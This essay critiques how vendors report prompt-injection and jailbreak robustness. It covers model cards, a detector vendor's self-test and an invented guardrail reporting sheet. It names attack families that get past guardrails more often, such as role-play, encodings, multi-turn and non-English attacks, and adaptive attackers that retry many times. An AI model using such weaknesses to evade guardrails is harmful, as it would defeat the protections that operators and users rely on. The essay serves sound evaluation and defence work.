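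Even within one card, the ranking of models can depend on the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 did better than the smaller Sonnet 5, with an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.9%. Sonnet 5 did better in another prompt injection test without safeguards, where Anthropic reports 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 3.70% for Opus 5. A buyer who saw only one of these results could easily pick the wrong model for her purposes.

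A test in which no attack succeeds does not show that the true success rate is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests follow some of Carlini and colleagues' advice. In the static test, half the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. In a second test, attackers adapt over a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any allowed attempt. This is much closer to what a determined attacker would experience than an average over single prompts. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so the tests measure only one layer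 of the product's defences.

The static comparison is biased against older models because OpenAI instructed the attacking models to break earlier GPT models, so the prompts suit those models' weaknesses. The card says that lower scores for them are expected. In a separate post, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company made those prompts in the same way, part of the gap exists because the attacks were developed against earlier models.

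OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and then used GPT-Red to test it. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, whereas the estimate from Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5%. The scenarios differ, so the figures need not match, but we would expect outside attacks to succeed more often if some of Astra's robustness were specific to GPT-Red.

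### A vendor tests its own product

Gate AI is a commercial detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks. Its developers tested it on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report in *GATE AI* that it caught 95.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.0%, with an F1 of 97.4%.

The Gate AI evaluation included several steps that vendors often neglect. It used the same threshold for every dataset and, where possible, compared Gate AI with a competitor at the competitor's false positive rate. It also included a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test and a long list of what had not been tested. But the headline figures come from a random split, so the detector had trained on other prompts from the same datasets. Even with that advantage, its F1 was only 80.2% on BIPIA, a set of indirect prompt injections, and 74.6% on ILION-Bench, which uses role-play. These datasets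 have just 125 and 400 prompts, so they have little effect on the overall figure.

| Headline claim | Qualification in the same paper |
|---|---|
| It catches 95.4% of attacks | The test leaves out attackers who adapt their prompts to the detector |
| The test covers 16 datasets | It leaves out images and speech, many languages, and attacks stored in an agent's memory for later |
| It scores each prompt with a detector that did not train on it | Public datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of the underlying language model |
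| The figures describe Gate AI | Customers get a version with extra training on private data, which may perform differently |

F1 is also a poor guide to how well the detector would work in a product. About 73% of the test prompts are attacks, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 84.4%. Of the test prompts that Gate AI flagged, 99.6% were attacks. If only one message in 1,000 were an attack, that share would fall to about 9%.

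Gate AI may still be a good detector. Its measured false positive rate is lower than those of many detectors described earlier, and its developers were open about the limits of their test. But a customer who copied "95.4%" into a risk assessment without the list of exclusions would be assuming that attackers never study the product.

### A reporting sheet for the 98% guardrail

A vendor could publish more useful results on a single page. The example below is for the guardrail that blocks 980 of 1,000 catalogued attacks, and all its figures are invented.

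The sheet begins with the conditions of the test:

- Version tested: the guardrail as sold, with training data collected up to 31 March.
- Threshold: set before testing and the same for every row. It blocks 30 of 1,000 harmless messages from a real shop, a false positive rate of 3%.
- Attacker: an ordinary customer who sees the chatbot's replies but not the guardrail's score, and whose account stays open after blocked messages.
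- Success: a forbidden answer detailed enough to use, with a person checking every case that the automated judge counts as a success.

Next come the results for attacks tried once each:

| Attacks | Attempts | Blocked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue: role-play | 700 | 697 (99.6%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| Catalogue: encodings | 150 | 147 (98%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Catalogue: spread over a conversation | 100 | 92 (92%) | 6 (6%) |
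| Catalogue: languages other than English | 50 | 44 (88%) | 3 (6%) |
| Whole catalogue | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| New instances of the same four families, written in May | 300 | 270 (90%) | 12 (4%) |
| Eight new families, 25 attacks each | 200 | 70 (35%) | 52 (26%) |

The 98% block rate depends heavily on role-play attacks, which make up 70% of the catalogue. If all four attack families were equally common, the same guardrail would block about 94%.

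The 35% for new families is the least certain figure in the table. With 200 attacks, the sampling error looks modest, at about seven percentage points either way. But the sheet should also show how much the block rate varied between families. If the guardrail blocked 4% of attacks from one family and 92% from another, the average is a poor guide to how it would handle a ninth family.

The final part of the sheet gives the results of an adaptive test. A program tries to reach 50 forbidden goals, rewriting its prompt after each failure:

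| Attempts allowed per goal | Goals reached with the guardrail | Goals reached without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 50 (4%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| 10 | 9 of 50 (18%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| 100 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| 200 | 29 of 50 (58%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

The column without the guardrail shows that the program is a competent attacker, so its failures against the guardrail are evidence that the guardrail stops some attacks. Doubling the number of attempts from 100 to 200 still added five goals, so a patient attacker could achieve more than 58%. The guardrail does help, though. An attacker who gives up after ten attempts reaches 18% of his goals with it and 76% without it.

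The false positive rate has to stay fixed across these rows. Otherwise the vendor could use a strict threshold for the attacks and a lenient one for the harmless messages, and the sheet would describe a product that no customer gets. A vendor that offers several settings should publish a separate sheet for each. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, which a busy shop might prefer, every block rate in the first table would probably be lower.

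A shop that mostly faces copied attack prompts can use the catalogue rows. A shop whose chatbot issues refunds should look at the row for 200 attempts, and ask who wrote the attacking program and how long they spent on it.
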